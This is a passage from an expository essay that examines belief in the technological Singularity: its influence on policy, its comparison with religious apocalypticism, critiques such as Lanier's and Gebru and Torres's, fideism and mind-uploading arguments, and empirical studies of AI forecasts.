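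Kurzweil then spoke to Congress in support of a nanotechnology bill, which became law in December 2003. Geraci reports that the final text reflected concern about cyborgs and superhuman machines. In 2007 a report by Congress's Joint Economic Committee cited Kurzweil and discussed the Singularity as a reason to expect enormous effects from nanotechnology. The same year, a study for the British government treated intelligent machines as a serious but unlikely possibility.

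The named people, testimony and printed reports that Geraci cites are strong evidence that the idea reached officials, but much weaker evidence that it changed what they did. He writes that advocacy "by Kurzweil and others" led Congress to double its spending on nanotechnology, but he does not separate Kurzweil's influence from that of the scientists and companies who also wanted the money. The federal nanotechnology programme was under way before Kurzweil testified. A law that mentions superhuman machines as a concern may be due as much to Joy's warning as to Kurzweil's optimism.

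Geraci's evidence about engineers has similar limits. He publicised a survey through robots.net and elsewhere, and 30% of the robotics enthusiasts who answered had read at least one book of this kind. People who answer such a survey are probably keener than most. At Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, where Moravec had worked, many people told Geraci that they had never discussed these claims. In his summary, he calls belief in superhuman machines and uploading "ubiquitous" in Western discussion of robotics, but he concedes in the article that uploading was not yet a household word.

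### Should academics study it?

Philosophers of computing held conference sessions on the Singularity in 2007 and 2009. Chalmers, who spoke at the 2009 Summit, published his analysis of the argument in 2010, and the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* ran 26 commentaries on it in 2012. Springer then published *Singularity Hypotheses*, a 441-page collection that Eden edited with James Moor, Johnny Søraker and Eric Steinhart. The title is plural because the editors thought several different claims needed separate assessment, and they printed critical commentary alongside the essays. Contributors included the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who hoped to bring about a good Singularity, and the biologist Dennis Bray, one of the few dissenters at the 2010 Summit. Bray had argued there that a living cell can take on so many different chemical states that electronic circuits are a poor comparison.

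Some critics thought that even this much attention was a mistake. Horgan and the philosopher Alfred Nordmann had both opposed all talk of a Singularity in their essays in *IEEE Spectrum*, and other writers complained that it distracted people from present problems. Nordmann had explained the reasoning in a 2007 paper on the ethics of nanotechnology. He argued that a writer first supposes that some technology might arrive, then asks what people should do about it, and soon treats its arrival as settled. People then give an imaginary problem the time and concern that real ones need.

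Chalmers took the opposite view. He thought academics had neglected the subject because it sounded speculative, and that an event with such large consequences deserved careful thought even if nobody could be sure it would happen. The two positions differ mainly over whether anyone can say how likely the event is. If nobody can, the scale of its consequences alone is a poor reason to study it, because people could invent endless other catastrophes just as large. But a critic who thinks the Singularity is very unlikely also has to give reasons, and that involves studying it.

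## Does the belief have the structure of a religion?

The belief largely has the structure of a religion in the books of Moravec and Kurzweil. They promise a perfect world within decades, new bodies that never die and even the return of the dead, much as some ancient Jewish and Christian writers did. The resemblance is much weaker in Good and Vinge, who made no such promises. A belief can resemble a religion and still be true, so the comparison is more useful for explaining why people find the idea appealing than for judging whether the Singularity will happen.

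### "The Rapture for nerds"

Many American evangelical Christians expect the Rapture, when Christ will lift all true believers off the Earth. They base this on a letter in which Paul writes that living believers will rise into the clouds to meet Christ. John Nelson Darby, an Anglo-Irish preacher, taught in the 1830s that this would happen before Christ's final return. Hal Lindsey and Carole Carlson's *The Late Great Planet Earth* (1970) brought the idea to millions of readers. In the book, the saved receive bodies that never age or feel pain, while the people left behind face seven years of war and disaster.

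Calling the Singularity "the Rapture for nerds" implies that its believers are waiting for the same escape as Christians who expect the Rapture, with computers in place of Jesus. The phrase comes from Ken MacLeod's novel *The Cassini Division*. Its heroine, Ellen May Ngwethu, uses it to mock the uploaded minds near Jupiter, which her force guards humanity against. The Los Angeles Review of Books' *The Rapture of the Nerds by Charles Stross and Cory Doctorow* calls the phrase "clearly dismissive and ironic". MacLeod may not have invented it. In *Cory Doctorow and Charlie Stross*, a 2012 online conversation, Stross recalled MacLeod saying he had picked it up elsewhere.

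People who quote the joke rarely mention how the story turns out. Sullivan (2005), in *Which Singularity Don't You Want?*, pointed out that the nerds in the book are right, since they upload their minds and the copies are conscious. But the first uploaded minds go mad, and Ellen later destroys their sane descendants with comets. In *The True Knowledge vs. the Rapture for Nerds*, the reviewer Cosma Shalizi (1999) could not decide whether she had saved humanity or committed the worst mass murder in history. The novel therefore mocks the believers' hopes without treating the technology as impossible.

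Doctorow made a similar comparison in an article on the Lifeboat Foundation's website. He did not know whether the Singularity was "a spiritual or a technological belief system". Kurzweil's health advice reminded him of religious rules about purity, because its followers hope to live long enough to leave their flesh behind.

Lindsey's book and *The Singularity Is Near* share more than an escape from the body. Lindsey counted from the founding of Israel in 1948 and thought the last events could all take place within about 40 years. Kurzweil extrapolates trends in computing to a date 40 years after his book. Both describe stages that a careful reader can know in advance, and both end with the transformation of matter. Lindsey expects Christ to take the galaxy's atoms apart and reassemble them as a new heaven and earth, while Kurzweil expects intelligence to spread through the universe and reorganise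 it.

But they disagree about who brings this about. Lindsey believes that only God can save the world and that technology mostly gives people better ways to destroy it. In Kurzweil's account, people begin the process and the minds they create finish it. Rick Warren, the pastor who wrote the bestseller *The Purpose Driven Life*, agrees with transhumanists that human beings are unfinished. But he thinks their character is what needs to change, and he calls the promise that people can become gods Satan's oldest temptation. A Christian who believes this would see Kurzweil as a rival.

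### Geraci's four features

Geraci, a professor of religious studies, developed the comparison furthest. In its original sense, an apocalypse is a text in which God reveals hidden things, often including how the present world will end. Geraci's examples are 2 Baruch, 4 Ezra, 1 Enoch, Revelation and Paul's letters. Their writers expected that God would soon defeat the evil that makes good people suffer, and that the righteous would then live forever in a purified kingdom. Geraci called popular science books that follow this pattern "Apocalyptic AI".

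Geraci's *Apocalyptic AI* (2008) listed three features: alienation from the world, hope for a heavenly new one, and new bodies for its inhabitants. The later version, which Geraci and Robinson summarise, starts with dualism, the division of reality into a good part and a bad part. The table shows how each feature appears in the old and new books.

| Feature | Ancient texts | Moravec and Kurzweil |
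|---|---|---|
| Dualism | 4 Ezra: God made two worlds, the present one and a better one to come | The mind is valuable and the body holds it back |
| Alienation | 4 Ezra and 2 Baruch: the wicked prosper while Jerusalem lies in ruins | People learn slowly, forget quickly and die |
| A perfect world | Revelation: a new heaven and earth without death or pain | Virtual worlds, then a universe that thinks |
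| New bodies | Paul: a "spiritual body"; 2 Baruch: the righteous become like angels and stars | Uploaded minds in robots or virtual bodies |

Geraci supports the modern half with passages from Moravec and Kurzweil. In *Mind Children*, Moravec called the "wanton loss of knowledge and function" the worst thing about a person's death. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil wrote that people in a virtual environment would need only a virtual body. Moravec also suggested that future minds could simulate dead people in enough detail to bring them back. Kurzweil's father died in 1970, and Kurzweil hopes to bring him back this way, using boxes of his father's papers that he has kept. The plan assumes that a person is a pattern, so that an accurate replica is as good as the original, although Kurzweil had raised doubts about copies.

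The order of events is similar too. In Revelation, Christ rules on Earth for a thousand years before God replaces the old world with the New Jerusalem. Moravec expected robots to support people in comfortable retirement before machine minds replaced biological life. In both accounts, nobody can prevent the outcome. The ancient writers attributed this to God's plan, and Moravec and Kurzweil attribute it to evolution.

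The dualism is the hardest part of the comparison to accept. The ancient texts set good against evil and this age against the next, whereas Moravec and Kurzweil prefer minds to bodies. They also don't believe in souls that can exist without matter. They think a mind is something that matter does, and an uploaded mind still needs a computer. Sullivan argued that the Singularity is ultimately about "taking materialism seriously", because it treats the brain as a machine that people can understand and improve. Geraci can answer that a materialist may still regard the body as a burden. But that is a dualism about what is valuable, and it resembles the ancient texts less than the promise of new bodies does. That promise is a close match, because Paul also expected people to have bodies of a different kind, and not to live on as bare souls.

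Geraci acknowledges that some of the writers on his list do not fit all four features. The engineer Kevin Warwick expects people to add computers to their brains but keep their bodies. David Levy, who writes about robots, does not say clearly whether people will upload their minds.

Geraci thinks the religious pattern matters "regardless of whether those theologies make accurate predictions", because it gives governments and companies particular reasons to fund robotics and shapes what the public expects of robots. He does not argue that the forecasts are false. His evidence that these ideas reached officials and engineers is separate from the question of whether they resemble a religion.

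He goes further and calls transhumanism a religious movement, although most transhumanist groups describe themselves as philosophical or scientific. He relies on the historian David Chidester's definition of religion as the negotiation of what it means to be human in relation to the superhuman and the subhuman. Transhumanists certainly do this, but so does a parliament that debates experiments on animals or a novelist who writes about robots. Most transhumanists would not count as religious under a definition that requires gods or worship. Whether the movement is a religion therefore depends heavily on the definition, but readers can check the books for the four features.

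### A comparison with Japan

Geraci uses Japan to argue that a culture's religion affects how its people think about robots. In Shinto, *kami*, or sacred power, can be present in manufactured objects as well as in trees, rocks and rivers. When Japanese factories brought in their first industrial robots, Shinto priests sometimes held ceremonies and workers offered flowers. In 1928 Makoto Nishimura built a golden automaton for the celebrations of Emperor Hirohito's accession. It looked so much like a Buddhist sculpture that some visitors prayed to it.

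The roboticist Masahiro Mori later wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature, the potential to become a Buddha. Geraci warns against reading too much into this, because in Mori's Buddhism everything has that nature, and Mori has denied that anyone can be sure a robot will ever be conscious. Still, Mori gives robots a place in a sacred story that doesn't require people to leave their bodies or wait for the world to end.

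The examples show that the apocalyptic version is only one way to give robots religious meaning. They are weaker evidence of what caused the Western version. Japan differs from the United States in many ways besides religion, including its industry and postwar history, and a few striking ceremonies do not show what most Japanese engineers believe. Geraci says that scholars know very little about how other religious traditions affect robotics, and he later studied India.

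His claim that belief in the Singularity "results" from Jewish and Christian apocalypticism needs more evidence than a resemblance. People in many cultures have wanted to live forever, and Chinese alchemists looked for elixirs of immortality long before Revelation reached China. To show that one belief came from the other, a historian would have to trace how the ideas passed from religious writers to technical ones.

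### Did the idea descend from Christianity?

The historian David Noble tried to trace that line in *The Religion of Technology* (1997). He began with monks in early medieval Europe who came to see practical crafts as a way to recover the perfection Adam had lost. Joachim of Fiore, a 12th-century abbot, added the hope of a new age within history that people could help prepare. Noble followed these hopes through Christopher Columbus and the philosopher Francis Bacon to the engineers who built nuclear weapons, spacecraft and AI. He thought such hopes had led technologists to pursue transcendence at the expense of ordinary human needs.

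Noble's early cases are the most convincing, because Columbus and Bacon wrote about their religious aims. Joachim's only influence on a modern AI researcher who wants to build a better chess program may be that he helped shape a society that values technology and employs such researchers.

The philosopher John Gray argued in *Black Mass* (2007) that modern revolutionary movements, including communism and Nazism, took over the Christian belief that history is moving towards a final transformation. In *The Immortalization Commission* (2011) he wrote about attempts to defeat death, comparing Victorians who held séances with Bolsheviks who preserved Lenin's body, and he placed Kurzweil's hopes in the same tradition. Gray is persuasive that losing faith in God does not end the wish for salvation. But séances, embalming and computer forecasts have little else in common, so a theory that covers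 all of them cannot explain much about any one of them.

The essayist Meghan O'Gieblyn grew up as an evangelical Christian and studied at a Bible college before losing her faith. A few years later she read *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and became fascinated by its promises. In *God, Human, Animal, Machine* (2021), she describes how she eventually recognised in those promises the resurrection she had once believed in. Her experience is direct evidence that the idea of the Singularity can take the place of a lost religion, at least for one reader.

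O'Gieblyn also found a specific link in Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit priest and fossil hunter who died in 1955. Teilhard believed that evolution had produced life, then thought, then a layer of connected minds around the Earth, which he called the *noosphere*. In the 1940s he already counted radio and early electronic computers among its connections. He expected these minds to converge in God at what he called the Omega Point. Kurzweil's epochs follow a similar path from matter through life and mind to a universe that wakes up.

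Teilhard's friend Julian Huxley, a biologist who did not believe in God, gave the word "transhumanism" its modern use in the 1950s. O'Gieblyn treats Huxley's version as Teilhard's idea with the religion removed. The physicist Frank Tipler later borrowed the name "Omega Point" for a theory in which computers at the end of the universe bring back the dead. Transhumanism therefore has a real link to a Christian thinker, but some parts of the Singularity idea have other origins. Good reached the intelligence explosion by thinking about machine design, and Vinge reached his barrier through the problem of writing stories.

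### Does belief in the Singularity make people passive?

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist who helped develop virtual reality, was less interested in where the belief came from than in what it did to his colleagues. Lanier (2000), in *One Half a Manifesto*, called their outlook "cybernetic totalism" and listed six beliefs:

1. Patterns of information are the best way to understand reality.
2. People are nothing more than such patterns.
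3. Subjective experience is unreal or unimportant.
4. Something like Darwin's theory explains all creativity and culture.
5. Moore's law will improve the quality of software as well as its speed.
6. Computers will soon take control of matter and life, perhaps around 2020.

Lanier called the last belief an *eschatology*, a doctrine about the end of the world, and said the others prepare people to accept it. If a person is only a pattern, replacing people with better patterns seems like progress. If evolution can write software, nobody has to work out how intelligence arises. And if Moore's law guarantees the result, human choices no longer matter much. He compared this to Marxism because both teach that history can go only one way.

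He also described how believers could give up their own judgment without noticing. He wrote that a machine might pass the Turing test because the human judge had become less intelligent. As an example, he cited Americans who took out unneeded loans to get a better credit rating from a simple computer program. The program looked wise only because people had changed their behaviour to suit it. This point about software holds whether or not superhuman minds ever arrive.

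Lanier was less successful as a forecaster. He doubted that anyone could write software that would lead to superhuman intelligence, partly because large programs broke so easily, but AI systems now write a lot of working software. He was more careful about consciousness, comparing attempts to prove that computers could be conscious with attempts to prove that God exists. He admitted that his own refusal to grant computers moral standing also rested on faith.

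The science writer Adam Becker made a related charge in *More Everything Forever* (2025). According to Farrell (2026), in *What AI debates have to do with alchemy*, Becker traces a shared vision of endless life, energy and space to Kurzweil, Vinge and Yudkowsky. Becker thinks this vision lets people avoid difficult political problems, which they can solve only by accepting that resources and lives are limited. Farrell compares the vision with that of the alchemists whom Emperor Rudolf II supported in Prague, who also hoped for unlimited riches and endless life. Alchemists could want these things without expecting the world to end, so the comparison also links the wish for immortality to a tradition outside apocalypticism.

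Not every believer becomes passive, however. The Singularitarians of 2000 wanted to bring about the Singularity themselves, and people who now fear it campaign for laws and treaties. Both groups expect an apocalypse that depends on human effort, which gives them reason to act. Sandberg's old worry about passivity applies mainly to people who think the outcome is both certain and good.

### Race, empire and eugenics

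Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, added a political charge in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, Singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmism here means the hope of spreading engineered minds through space, and Rationalism is the movement that grew around Yudkowsky's writing. Effective altruists try to use evidence and reason to do as much good as possible, while longtermists give great weight to people who may live in the far future.

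Gebru and Torres argue that these movements inherited the aims of 20th-century eugenics, which tried to improve humanity by controlling who had children. They say the promise of utopia is now used to justify a race to build general AI, while the harm falls on people who already have little power. They recommend building systems for specific tasks, which engineers can define and test.

Huxley, who promoted transhumanism, was also president of Britain's Eugenics Society, so the historical link to eugenics is real. But an idea's early supporters do not determine what its present supporters want, and the seven movements have important disagreements. Some rationalists and effective altruists work for AI companies, while others want to stop those companies. Gebru and Torres partly answer this by arguing that people who warned about superintelligence also helped make it seem important enough to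 build. That may explain some of the race, though companies also have ordinary commercial reasons to compete.

Ali (2019), in *"White Crisis" and/as "Existential Risk," or the Entangled Apocalypticism of Artificial Intelligence*, made a similar criticism of Geraci himself. Geraci writes about "our traditionally religious concerns", and Ali asks whom "our" includes. He argues that the believers are mostly white, male and Western, and that Geraci barely mentions this. Geraci also says little about Islam, which is an important omission from a history of apocalyptic hopes because Christians in medieval Europe often defined themselves against it. Joachim of Fiore identified Saladin, the Muslim ruler who captured Jerusalem, as an Antichrist figure. Columbus held views like Joachim's and hoped to free Jerusalem from Muslim rule.

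Ali's second claim goes much further. By "White Crisis" he means the anxiety that follows when other people challenge white dominance. He suggests that talk of AI as a threat to human existence may be a strategy, though perhaps only a rhetorical one, for preserving that dominance. The make-up of a movement cannot establish this, because white men may worry about human extinction either out of fear for their own position or because they think a machine might kill everyone.

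Geraci and Robinson published Ali's essay in the symposium they introduced, and praised the essay for showing that scholars of religion and technology need to study race. In *Science borrowed salvation from Christianity. Then came new religious movement—Apocalyptic AI*, an extract from a later book on India and the United States, Geraci connects medieval apocalyptic thinking with Europe's encounters with Muslims.

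### Kurzweil and God

Kurzweil has made the religious comparison himself. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* he described his subject as a "spiritual quest", and *The Singularity Is Near* includes a dialogue with Bill Gates about the need for a new religion. Kurzweil says that older religions had to make death seem acceptable because people could do nothing about it, and that he wants no charismatic leader for the new one. When Gates asks whether this religion would have a God, Kurzweil replies, "Not yet," and adds that there will be one when the universe has become intelligent. He gave the same answer about God's existence in the documentary *Transcendent Man*.

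The answer is partly a joke, but it fits Kurzweil's theory. As he describes it, evolution keeps producing more knowledge, intelligence, beauty and creativity, which believers say God has without limit. These qualities never become infinite, so evolution only moves towards God. This reverses the Jewish and Christian belief that God existed first and made the world, because in Kurzweil's theory the world gradually makes something like God.

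*Using Technology to Deepen Democracy* (2007), a post on the blog Amor Mundi, matched the promises of such writers to three traditional attributes of God. Superintelligence stands in for knowing everything, greatly increased powers (especially very long life) for being able to do everything, and material abundance for perfect goodness. The last match is the weakest, because a rich world can still be cruel. Kurzweil's critics have often asked why superhuman minds should be kind, and the comparison helps show how easily a reader can assume they would be.

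Kurzweil nevertheless denied that he was looking for a substitute for religion. In the same book he wrote that he began studying trends to time his inventions, and that accepting the Singularity was a matter of understanding, not faith. Both accounts can be true, since he may have started with charts and then noticed that they pointed to something he, like many other people, badly wanted. Even if his conclusions sound religious, that does not show that this wish affected his reasoning.

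### What does not fit?

The Singularity lacks several important parts of apocalyptic religion. No God decides when it will happen. Believers have no scripture, and they dispute Kurzweil's dates and arguments freely. They also expect no last judgment. In Revelation, God judges the dead by what they have done, while Kurzweil's future is open to anyone who lives long enough and can get the technology. Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, suspects that salvation would then depend on wealth.

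Danger also plays a different role. Apocalyptic texts describe plenty of danger, but they were meant to comfort people who were suffering, and they assure the faithful that God will win. Good and Vinge gave no such assurance. The intelligence explosion also doesn't depend on any of Geraci's four features, so people who accept Good's and Vinge's arguments need not expect uploading, a perfect world or the return of the dead.

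The anthropologist Beth Singler includes fear in the comparison with religion. In *Existential Hope and Existential Despair in AI Apocalypticism and Transhumanism* (2019), she compares the optimism at a transhumanist conference with the darker expectations on the online forum LessWrong. About 60 people, most of them young white men, attended the conference at a British university. One speaker wanted to redesign human beings to end their suffering, and some of the audience worried that this would lead to the drugged contentment of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. Singler finds anxiety behind both the hope and the despair, since people who long for a new world are usually unhappy with the present one. Her study shows that the same technology can inspire both moods, though the two groups are too small to establish how common either is.

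Thelot extends the pattern to people who expect AI to destroy humanity. Its stages are a corrupt world, a prophecy, a time of suffering, a threat to human existence, a rescue and a utopia. In the AI version, researchers rescue humanity by making a superintelligence share human values. Thelot concludes that warnings about AI should have less influence on policy and are more interesting as expressions of ancient fears.

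That conclusion does not follow, as the campaign against smallpox shows. Smallpox was killing about two million people a year when the World Health Organization's members resolved in 1966 to wipe it out within a decade. Health workers struggled through wars and new outbreaks with a vaccine that would save everyone, and hoped for a world without the disease. This fits five of Thelot's six stages, and lacks only the threat to humanity's existence. The last natural case occurred in 1977, so the prophecy came true within a year of its date. Thelot also gives the example of scientists who divert an asteroid at the last moment. If an asteroid were approaching, the warning's resemblance to an old story would be no reason to ignore it.

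A pattern this loose fits almost any large hope or fear. Geraci's version is stricter, and excludes the smallpox campaign, which did not treat bodies as a burden or promise to raise the dead. But it also limits the critics' comparison to Moravec, Kurzweil and people who share their hopes, leaving out many who simply expect machines to become much more intelligent than people.

### Heaven or extinction

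The comparison returned to the news in September 2026, when an Anthropic researcher resigned and warned that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. That week, in *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition*, Gilman (2026) published a conversation with Kevin Kelly, the *Wired* editor who had argued in 2006 that the Singularity is always near. The title refers to a phrase associated with Eric Voegelin, a political philosopher who thought that communists and fascists had taken the Christian hope for the end of history and tried to achieve it through politics. Gilman, a historian, applies this idea to AI companies. He thinks their leaders see themselves as prophets, and that it makes little difference whether they promise abundance or extinction.

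The description suits a chief executive who says a product will end disease and poverty, but it suits the warnings less well. Voegelin was writing about people who wanted to bring about the end of history, whereas the researcher who resigned wanted to prevent a disaster. Gilman's stronger evidence concerns people who think AI could kill everyone but keep building it because they trust themselves more than their competitors. Their trust in themselves resembles a small group's belief in its special mission, though a fear of being overtaken could produce the same behaviour.

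Kelly, who is a Christian, told Gilman that there was something to "the rapture of the nerds". He noticed that people expect AI either to make everyone immortal or to kill everyone, with nothing in between, which he found "kind of silly". He calls himself a "protopian", someone who expects life to improve slowly and unevenly, with each improvement creating new problems. He also argued that people recognise a singularity only afterwards. Language, for example, transformed human life, but nobody at the time could have said beforehand that it would.

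*The Eschatological Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Singler and Watts, 2024) likewise compares AI research to groups that await a second coming, because the goal of matching human intelligence always seems to lie ahead. A receding goal can be a sign of failed prophecy, but it can also mean that people keep raising the standard as machines meet the old one, which would be a poor reason to doubt further progress. Kelly's middle way has a similar limit. People drawn to stories about heaven and hell may well neglect ordinary outcomes, but their neglect does not make those outcomes more likely.

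## Is the belief held on faith rather than evidence?

The belief is held partly on faith. People who expect superhuman machines can point to arguments and measurements that others can check, and at least one prominent sceptic has changed his mind because of what machines learned to do. The promise of immortality and claims that the Singularity is certain rest much more on faith.

### Does the origin of a belief matter?

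The *genetic fallacy* is the mistake of judging a claim by where it came from. The German chemist August Kekulé said he thought of benzene's ring structure while daydreaming about a snake biting its own tail. A daydream is poor evidence for a chemical structure, but later experiments showed that benzene does have a ring. In the same way, Geraci may be right that belief in mind uploading is "the result of" Jewish and Christian hopes, but uploading could still be possible.

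The origin does matter when people accept a claim on someone's word. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities, shows how much. If an expert believes a claim, then

new odds = old odds × P(she believes it, if true) / P(she believes it, if false).

Suppose the odds of a coming Singularity are even, and someone is nine times as likely to believe in it if it is coming as if it is not. Her belief then raises the odds to nine to one. But if she longs to live forever and would believe either way, the odds stay even. So wishful thinking can make her opinion worthless as evidence, but it does not make the claim less likely than it was before she spoke. It matters even less when she offers reasons that others can check, such as the falling price of computing.

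### The charge of fideism

Selmer Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello accused believers in the Singularity of *fideism*, which is belief that rests on faith, with little or no evidence. Their chapter appeared in *Singularity Hypotheses*, the 2012 collection edited by Eden and others. They were interested in events that are important, unseen and distant in time, such as the Resurrection.

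1. People can believe in such an event because of a valid argument whose premises are all at least probable, because of what they perceive directly, or on faith.
2. The main argument for the Singularity is the one from Good and Chalmers, in which people build human-level AI, which builds better AI, which builds superintelligence.
3. This argument is valid, but its premises are not all probable, and nobody has perceived a superintelligence.
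4. Belief in the Singularity therefore rests on faith.

They did not conclude that the Singularity won't happen. Bringsjord and Bringsjord (2011) had been harsher the year before in an abstract with the same title as the chapter, *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*. They called the belief "a religious view of the lowest order" unless someone could support it with reason or observation.

The argument depends on its third step. Bringsjord and colleagues first showed that human-level AI is not certain. A Turing machine, the idealised computer that Turing described in 1936, can compute anything an ordinary computer can. If human minds can do more than any Turing machine, ordinary computers might never match them, and logic alone cannot rule this out. In a reply printed with the chapter, the transhumanist writer Michael Anissimov answered that decades of research on the mind suggest that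 brains do nothing a Turing machine could not. In any case, hardly anything about the future is certain, so a lack of certainty does not make a belief fideistic.

The three argued that human-level AI was not even probable, pointing out that a bright toddler could use language far better than any machine. They added that no machine could read the mathematical description of a simple function, like those in beginners' programming classes, and write a program to compute it. Vinge replied that this sounded feasible with the computers of 2012. By 2026 AI systems were routinely writing such programs and conversing far better than toddlers, so both tests now support the premise the three doubted.

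They also objected that believers never explain how superhuman intelligence would differ from human intelligence. They did not think speed alone was enough, because a fast enough computer could play perfect chess just by checking every possible game. Vinge answered that a machine that passed the Turing test and then ran much faster than a person would be a clear enough goal. People can also recognise a difference before they can explain it. Doctors, for example, prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone discovered how it relieves pain.

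A commenter in the forum thread *Charlie Stross* objected that the authors set out to debunk arguments for the Singularity, so they can hardly say that its believers have none. Someone who believes something because of a bad argument is mistaken, but isn't believing it on faith.

The authors' standard is also too lenient in one respect, because an argument with probable premises can have an improbable conclusion. If each of the three steps to superintelligence has a 70% chance once the previous ones have happened, the chance of all three is

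0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 34%.

Each of the three steps needs a chance of almost 80% before superintelligence becomes more likely than not. If each step has a 70% chance, the overall chance is about one in three, and believing that takes no faith. Someone who gives each step 70% but is sure of the Singularity passes the authors' test, even though they are more confident than their premises justify.

### Can a copied mind be the same person?

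The charge of faith is stronger against claims about immortality. In another chapter of the same book, "Software Immortals: Science or Faith?", the philosopher Diane Proudfoot examined *patternism*, Kurzweil's term for the idea that a person is a pattern of information. If patternism is true, people survive death whenever a computer runs their pattern.

Proudfoot argued that treating a person as a pattern leads to contradictions. Suppose that a woman, A, dies and engineers start two copies of her, B and C. If having the same pattern makes someone the same person, A is B and A is also C, so B is C, even if B lives on the web and C is in a robot near a distant star. Upgrades create a similar problem. If a person is a pattern, changing the pattern replaces the person, so an uploaded mind must either stay as it is or die. Requiring only that the old and new patterns be close does not help much,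 because many small changes add up to a large one.

Kurzweil conceded that a copy made during his lifetime would not be him, but wrote that his philosophy "remains based on patternism" despite such dilemmas. Proudfoot compared this with Voltaire's description of faith as believing what seems false to our understanding. Scientists also keep theories with known problems, as astronomers did with Newton's theory of gravity for more than 50 years after finding that Mercury's orbit did not quite fit it. But Newton's theory had correctly predicted many other observations, and patternism has no such record. Kurzweil suggested that a judge could test an upload by trying to tell it from the original person, yet he also thought that no objective test can detect consciousness. Proudfoot's comparison with faith therefore seems fair on this point.

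In his published reply, the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen agreed that the technical vision closely parallels the religious one, but accused Proudfoot of "analytic nitpicking". He argued that people change almost completely between birth and old age but remain themselves because the change is continuous. By that standard, a person could survive if electronic parts gradually replaced biological ones, as in Moravec's neuron-by-neuron surgery. But someone an AI rebuilt decades after death, as Kurzweil hopes will happen with his father, would be a new person.

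Proudfoot also discussed *terror management theory*, in which psychologists propose that people believe in immortality to control their fear of death. She avoided the genetic fallacy by noting that such a motive would not disprove the Singularity hypothesis.

### Imagined futures and failed apocalypses

Pinker wrote in *IEEE Spectrum*'s 2008 report that being able to picture a future does not make it likely or even possible, and cited the domed cities, jet packs and nuclear-powered cars promised in his childhood. He was right about that, but Good and Chalmers also offered arguments. His list of failures can't show how often such visions fail, because it leaves out those that came true, such as the moon landings and video calls that people his age had also grown up with stories about. He added that processing power does not magically solve every problem. That is true, but learning programs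 have since improved enormously with more computing power and data, so processing power mattered more than he implied.

Geraci drew a different lesson from the past. In an article for CenSAMM, a British centre that studies apocalyptic movements, he observed that no apocalyptic vision has ever come true and asked why anyone should believe the latest ones. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace had a rule that puts a rough number on this. If something has failed to happen on each of n occasions, its chance on the next is

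1/(n + 2).

After 200 failed apocalypses, the chance that the next one comes true would be about 0.5%.

The rule depends on all the predictions being of the same kind, but Geraci himself granted that people can measure technological progress but not a prophet's dream. In October 1903, after another flying machine had crashed, *The New York Times* suggested that a working one might take one to ten million years. The Wright brothers flew ten weeks later. They had tested wing shapes in a wind tunnel, so the failures of earlier inventors were a poor guide to their chances. Past failures are an even poorer guide to predictions of human extinction, because nobody would be alive to record a correct one.

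Geraci's argument was stronger when he compared what Kurzweil and Moravec had promised with the products they worked on. He pointed out that Kurzweil's team at Google was working on suggested replies to emails, and that Moravec had gone on to design warehouse robots. He argued that the step from these to godlike machines was much larger than either man admitted.

In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, Horgan asked Yudkowsky what was so great about Bayes' theorem. Yudkowsky talked about having well-calibrated beliefs, whether about global warming or milk at the supermarket. If a well-calibrated forecaster calls a hundred things 90% likely, about 90 of them happen. Calibration is a good standard for separating evidence from faith, but the Singularity would be a single event, so nobody can use calibration to check Yudkowsky's confidence in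 advance.

### Do people expect it just in time?

If wishful thinking determined the forecasts, people would tend to predict the Singularity just before they expected to die. Kevin Kelly named this pattern the *Maes-Garreau law*, after the computer scientist Pattie Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau. Maes had reportedly gathered public predictions of mind uploading and found that each person expected it when they would be about 70. According to AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law*, Kelly heard this from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, and nobody kept the data. Kelly's own small search showed only that many people expected the Singularity within their lifetimes.

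*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) tested the Maes-Garreau law on 257 predictions made since the 1950s, which researchers at the Singularity Institute had collected. Of these, 95 gave a timeline for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong and Sotala reduced each timeline to a single date and compared it with the forecaster's life expectancy. If the law held, most of the dates would fall close to the forecaster's expected death, but they did not.

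AI Impacts tested the law differently, by correlating age with predicted waiting time in a later version of the data. If the law held, each extra year of age should shorten the predicted wait for AI by about a year, so the correlation should be strongly negative. It was −0.017, so age accounted for about 0.03% of the variation in predicted waiting times.

These tests are evidence against wishful thinking as a main cause of AI forecasts, but they do not rule it out for forecasts of the Singularity. Uploading might save people from death, while human-level AI alone would not, so Maes could still have been right about the people she studied. Kurzweil is a difficult case because he can expect to live to 2045 only if medicine advances as he hopes.

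Armstrong and Sotala found support for an old joke that AI is always about 20 years away. The most common forecasts put it 15 to 25 years ahead, which is soon enough to interest an audience but far enough away that few people will remember the forecast if it is wrong. A commenter in the forum thread *How We’re Predicting AI — or Failing to* added that forecasters rarely cited one another and that many dates looked like individual guesses. If people guessing separately in different decades keep predicting the same wait, their estimates probably depend more on how people forecast than on the technology. Selection could explain part of the pattern, though, since someone who expects AI in 80 years has less reason to publish a prediction.

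The paper's best-known finding, that experts and non-experts made similar forecasts, turned out to be a mistake. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace 2016) showed that Armstrong and Sotala had misread a spreadsheet column. The column recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether an expert had made it, and Kurzweil, Moravec and Good each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong recounted the forecasts by profession.

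| Forecasters | AI in 10–25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

General AI researchers, who try to build machines with broad human-like abilities, were the most optimistic. They may have known more than the others, or they may have chosen the field because they already expected it to succeed soon. The groups were small, so the exact percentages mean little.

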